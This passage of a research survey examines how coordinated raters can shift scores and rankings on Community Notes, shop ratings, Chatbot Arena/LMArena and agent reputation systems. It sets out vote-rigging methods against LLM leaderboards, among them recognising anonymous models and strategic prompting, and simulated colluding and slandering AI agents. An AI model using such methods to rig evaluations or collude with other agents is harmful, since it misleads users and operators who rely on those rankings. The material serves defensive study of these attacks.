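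New accounts also start with full weight, because the penalty pulls sensitivity towards 1. An account that rates at random keeps more than half of its weight for about its first 24 ratings, assuming the same typical quality. The model also still treats such an account as politically neutral, so sensitivity does little to protect notes against a wave of new accounts. Goyal and colleagues mention starting everyone at zero instead, as the Influence Limiter nearly does, but this would slow the publication of good notes.

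A large enough coalition can manipulate the score without first earning weight. Goyal and colleagues note that coordinated groups can shift the estimated quality, which is the standard for measuring every rater's sensitivity. Honest raters would then lose weight for disagreeing with the coalition. X's existing filter failed in the same way in Truong and colleagues' simulations.

Weighting raters by how predictable they are is worse. When Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to raters whose ratings the original model predicts well, this favoured the most partisan raters, because politics alone predicts their ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes a related method that weights raters by how stable their ratings are after accounting for a note's content and the rater's usual level.

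*Auditing the Auditors* also reports a side effect of rewarding consensus. Contributors in the minority increasingly aligned their ratings with the majority's, and controversial topics received fewer notes than other topics. The paper proves, in a model of contributor behavior, that penalties for departing from the consensus amplify conformity. Agreement is then weaker evidence of quality, because some raters are predicting the consensus instead of judging the note.

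### A second axis of disagreement

Goyal and colleagues argue that their model does not penalize honest political dissent, because the political term absorbs it. This assumes that a single axis captures the dissent. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested that assumption by refitting the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes.

The second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions of unseen ratings. On a later, smaller data set, the typical error fell from 0.309 with one axis to 0.290 with two, while a third axis lowered it further by less than 0.001. They also estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on those topics. For COVID, the second axis lowered the error from 0.335 to 0.271. The axis therefore reflects a lasting difference between raters,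 though the test doesn't prove that the difference is trust in institutions.

Notes that divide raters along this second axis are rarely published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division among raters, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Adding the axis to the model would not change this by itself, because the estimated quality of these notes is also low in the two-axis fit. X would have to decide whether to require support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

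If a model has only one axis, an honest group that differs from others on a second axis could look like a group of bad raters. Part of the group's disagreement would end up in d, the remainder that determines sensitivity, and the model could give its members less weight. Goyal and colleagues repeated their prediction and speed tests with two axes and found similar gains, but they did not repeat the attack tests.

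Selvam and colleagues defend the single axis by arguing that extra ones might capture differences in tone or humour, which would let a note qualify by bridging a trivial divide. Evidence from COVID and Ukraine notes suggests that the second axis captures more than such trivial differences.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Current data often fit both honest disagreement and manipulation. X sometimes withdraws a note after displaying it, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that opposition from raters with dissimilar views contributes to this. That opposition may be honest disagreement that removes poor notes, or it may be a coordinated campaign. Activity levels don't distinguish the two either. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), 20% of raters produce 80% of the ratings, and a small group of enthusiasts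 can dominate a note's ratings without planning to.

Truong and colleagues suggest that a drop in the publication rate of only one side's notes may be a sign of manipulation. In their simulations, coordinated bad raters cut the rate for targeted notes from about 20% to 1%, while the rate for other notes hardly changed. To use this signal, the operator must know which side each note is on, but the algorithm's own estimates become unreliable during an attack.

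A better test would use attacks with known ground truth. Researchers could add a coalition to a copy of the real ratings, with members chosen by people who know the scoring rule and have time to build up honest records. Independent fact-checkers would judge the targeted notes, so that each model's error could be measured against their judgments rather than its own earlier estimate. The test would also need groups of raters known to be honest and to hold minority views, such as verified doctors or residents of a region, to measure how much each method wrongly reduces their weight. X could contribute the records of accounts it has suspended for coordinated rating and the evidence against them.

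Researchers would also need stable data, but X publishes only the newest snapshot. When Andreou and Sirivianos returned for a further test, the file that had given them 212.9 million ratings was gone, and the July 2026 version had 55.7 million after the same filtering.

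## When a small shift changes a ranking or a decision

The earlier bounds limit how far a coalition can move a score, but decisions often depend on a ranking or cut-off based on that score. A shopper may buy the top-ranked kettle, and a software agent may call only services that score above a cut-off. A coalition can change both choices while barely moving any score.

Suppose a coalition can move any item's score by up to s in either direction. By raising one item and lowering another, it can reverse the order of any two items whose scores are less than 2s apart. It can also lift an item over a threshold it misses by less than s.

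For the mean of star ratings, the condition is easy to work out. Take two items with n honest ratings each, and let the coalition add k fives to the lower one and k ones to the higher one. The higher item's lead in total stars is n times the gap between the means, and each pair of false ratings cuts that lead by four. The order therefore changes when the gap is less than

4k/n.

### Five closely ranked kettles

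Suppose a shop sells five kettles, A to E, with 100 honest ratings each. Kettle E ranks last, and its seller considers two attacks. In the first, four accounts each give E five stars and every other kettle one star. In the second, the seller adds no ratings to E and gives its rivals 14 one-star ratings: five to A, four to B, three to C and two to D.

| Kettle | Honest mean | After the first attack | After the second attack |
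|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.40 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| B | 4.36 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| C | 4.33 | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| D | 4.29 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| E | 4.25 | 4.28 | 4.25 |

E rises from last to first in both cases. In the first attack, false ratings make up only 3.8% of each kettle's total, and no score moves by more than 0.13 stars. In the second, an operator who checks only the winner's ratings will find nothing wrong. The seller would need 26 false fives to move E to first by adding ratings to E alone.

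False ratings can move a mean across a threshold just as easily. If the shop gives a badge to kettles with a mean of at least 4.3, C loses its badge after one false one-star rating, and D gains one after two false five-star ratings.

A better aggregate does not solve the problem. The median would probably leave several of these kettles tied, as it did with Garcin and colleagues' hotels. The two-worlds argument also applies to rankings. If 10% of ratings may be false, at least 10% of the higher-rated item's ratings are fives, and at least 10% of the lower-rated item's are ones, then no rule can determine which item is better when their means are less than 0.4 stars apart.

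### Who loses from a wrong order

A bound on the score gives buyers some protection. If every published score is within s of the honest one, the top-ranked item has an honest score at most 2s below the best. In the example, a shopper who buys E instead of A gets an item whose honest score is 0.15 stars lower, a difference few people would notice. This assumes that the honest mean measures what the shopper cares about.

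A small ranking error can harm sellers much more than buyers. First place may bring many more sales than fifth place even when the items are nearly identical, so a seller wrongly moved down the ranking can lose most of its customers, even though those customers end up with an item almost as good.

A user who relies on a threshold can raise it by s, which guarantees that every accepted item would meet the original threshold on honest ratings alone. Some good items will then be rejected. In the ERC-8004 registry, one false rating was enough to lift the median agent's score to 90, and with s that large, almost no item could pass the raised threshold.

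### Leaderboards built on pairwise votes

Public rankings of language models are a good test case because developers compete for the top places and the leading models often have very similar scores. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a user submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

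1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The fitted strengths are the values that make the observed votes most likely. On the scale commonly used to publish them, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time.

If two models with a ten-point gap played only each other, 10,000 times, the better one would win about 5,144 matches. A coalition would need to add 289 votes to reverse the order, or 2.8% of the new total. With a million matches, it would need more false votes, but still 2.8% of the total.

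#### Simulated vote rigging

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on copies of the site's voting records, using about 1.7 million real votes, so the attacks never affected the real leaderboard. The simulations assumed that attackers could recognise a chosen model's anonymous answers 95% of the time. The attackers voted only when they thought that model was present. Because the site picks each pair of models, they had to submit far more prompts than votes.

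| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who also voted on pairs that did not include their model. This works because the Bradley-Terry method estimates all the models' strengths together, so a vote between two other models can still change the target model's rank. With 20,000 added votes, slightly over 1% of the total, this strategy raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when attackers voted only on pairs that included their model.

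Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but attackers can avoid it by varying their votes.
- Flagging users whose votes differ from normal voting patterns worked until about 20% of the attackers' votes imitated honest ones. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
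- Discarding votes against a strong favourite left gains of six or seven places even at the strictest setting.

The strictest version of the third defence ignores any vote against a model that should win more than 70% of the time. If the model's true win rate is 71%, honest users vote against it in 29% of matches, and the filter discards all of those votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also describes a defence that shows users slightly altered scores, so that attackers who vote in line with the public ranking to look normal can be detected. Larger alterations make these attackers easier to detect but also misplace more models in the ranking that other users see.

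The same work estimates that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440. Limiting each account to 100 prompts would raise this cost, because moving the fifth model to first would then take 2,060 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts might add about $2.20 per prompt, or some $450,000 for the same attack. This may be an overestimate, because the attack that Min and colleagues simulated also worked with new prompts.

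#### The operator's response

The two research groups told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August and September 2024. The site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already used bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and they worked with the first group on further measures, including CAPTCHAs and user logins.

LMArena (2025) states in its leaderboard policy that it publishes its ranking code as open source, releases a fraction of its data for outside audits, and logs changes to its method. Outsiders can therefore check how the published votes lead to the scores, but they cannot look for false votes in the private data.

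#### How few votes support the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the leader. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. The two votes that changed the leader were both losses by the runner-up, GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

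A vote pulls on a model's estimated strength in proportion to how unexpected the result is, so upsets matter most. A loss in an even match has a pull of 0.5, while a loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning has a pull of 0.95. No vote can have a pull above 1, but two votes were enough to close the gap between the top two models.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the analysis to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows the fewest changes each search found that replaced the leader. The searches stopped after changing 5% of the votes.

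| Data set | Votes | Deleted, Huang and colleagues | Deleted, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

The two searches are approximate, so a smaller set of votes may be enough in any of these cases. For WebDev Arena, one search found a set of deletions ten times as large as the other's. A result of "None found" is therefore weak evidence that adding votes could not change the leader.

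Reversing votes, a form of replacement, took fewer changes than adding votes, as the theory of the two kinds of contamination suggests. Rankings on MT-bench were much harder to change than those on the other data sets. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

These counts show that the data barely distinguished first place from second. They do not measure how hard an attack would be, because an outsider cannot delete votes, and the count of nine added votes assumes that the attacker can choose which models meet. Users lose little by choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models.

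One remedy is to rank a model above another only when the difference exceeds the likely sampling error. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a reversal only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped in the new order, it took about 13 times as many changes on average. In some data sets, changes within the 5% limit still produced such a reversal. Confidence intervals account for chance but not for a coalition of dishonest raters, so an operator who expects false votes would have to widen them further.

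#### Changing ranks without false votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the data set. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, and 2% of the main text leaderboard's five million votes would be 100,000. The easiest models to promote were just below a cluster of slightly better ones, because a small gain in score moved them past many rivals.

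Two of their other attacks do not need anyone to vote dishonestly. An attacker can submit many prompts on a subject that suits the target model and vote for the better answer every time, or enter extra models that beat the target's rivals more often than they beat the target. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two together by up to 45.

Bounds based on the share of dishonest raters do not cover these attacks, because the attacker changes which comparisons people make and every vote can still be honest. To reduce the effect of added models, Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter selective prompting, they suggest grouping prompts by subject and giving each group equal weight.

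### Software agents that rate one another

In September 2026, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, described Cairn, a service through which software agents look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and rate them afterwards from 0 to 1. Cairn calculates a score as

½ + c(μ − ½).

Here μ is the average rating, including one imaginary rating of 0 and one of 1, and c is a confidence level that rises from 0 towards 1 as evidence accumulates. A rating's influence halves every three days. A single rating of 0 lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

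The simulation includes six kinds of agent, and only slanderers and colluders give false ratings. The first three columns of the table describe how each kind behaves.

| Agent | Answers | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Sometimes right | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its own group | 1 for its own group, 0 for others |
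| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

While slanderers were a clear minority, they caused almost no false alarms about honest agents. When there were almost as many slanderers as honest raters, nearly every honest agent came under suspicion. Detection of colluders also dropped sharply once they were no longer a minority.

Theory predicts this share if the operator flags agents that score below 0.5. Because c is positive, a score is below 0.5 exactly when μ is, so the confidence level limits the size of the shift but doesn't affect whether an agent is flagged. With ratings of only 0 and 1, μ falls below 0.5 when zeros outnumber ones. The mean then leads to the same decision as the median, which explains how a system based on averages can withstand nearly half of its raters being dishonest.

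Honest agents in the simulation are always right, so they have the widest possible margin. If an agent is right 80% of the time, its honest ratings average 0.8, and slanderers need more than 37.5% of the ratings to push its score below 0.5. If it is right 60% of the time, they need about 17%.

Decisions based on the score also affect the evidence that arrives later. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified persistent liars perfectly. When agents refused to deal with anyone who scored below 0.5 or had too little evidence, the F1 measure, which combines missed liars and false accusations, fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Agents with low scores got no more work, so they received no new ratings that could confirm they were liars. This rule may still have protected users, because it sent the liars little work.

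### Paid evaluators of model outputs

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that pays the operators of language models according to scores from evaluator programs. For each output, the network draws three evaluators at random from a pool of five and combines their scores, which run from 0 to 10.

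Even without an attack, one of the five evaluators tended to give lower scores as quality rose. The median of all five scores had a correlation of 0.75 with a reference measure of quality, compared with 0.58 for the mean. One unreliable rater in five is well below the share the median can tolerate.

They then made some evaluators dishonest and tested several shares. The table shows how much the average payment changed when 80% were dishonest.

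| Attack | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | Weights based on past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large errors in random directions | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did worse than the mean when the dishonest evaluators all pushed in one direction, as expected in theory when most evaluators are dishonest. When four of the five evaluators are dishonest, every panel of three includes at least two of them, so they always control the median. The mean still gives an honest evaluator a third of the weight whenever one is on the panel. With only three scores, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, so the experiment does not test trimming separately.

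Even if only two of the five raters are dishonest, they sit on the same panel 30% of the time, and they then control the median.

Weighting evaluators by past agreement made almost no difference. The system lowers an evaluator's weight only when its score is more than five points from the combined score, so an evaluator that shifts each score by less than that can gain weight. Tian and colleagues report that many weights rise to the maximum, which leaves something close to a plain mean.

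### Evidence that would test the bounds

The simulated attackers were often weaker than the adversary in the theorems. Cairn's slanderers follow one fixed rule, and Tian and colleagues' evaluators subtract a fixed amount instead of choosing the most damaging score. Random noise from 80% of evaluators changed the average payment by only about 1% under the plain mean, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. A worst-case bound is too pessimistic for raters like these, but the result is weak evidence of what a coalition that adapts to the aggregation rule could do.

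A live test could show whether real coalitions come close to the bounds. With an operator's consent, independent teams could each control a known number of accounts and try to promote randomly chosen items without knowing the honest ratings in advance. The operator would remove their ratings afterwards. If skilled teams repeatedly achieved only a small part of the largest shift possible for their share of the ratings, operators could reasonably plan for less than the worst case. None of the leaderboard studies tried this on a live site, and Fleisig and colleagues list it as future work.

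The bounds would be too narrow if users made much worse choices even though every score stayed within its limit. To check this, an operator could record which items users chose during such a test and later measure the items' quality independently. A loss of more than 2s would mean that something other than the immediate shift had contributed, such as an early change in rank that altered which items users later rated. Selective prompting needs a separate test, in which the operator keeps every vote honest and varies only the mix of prompts.
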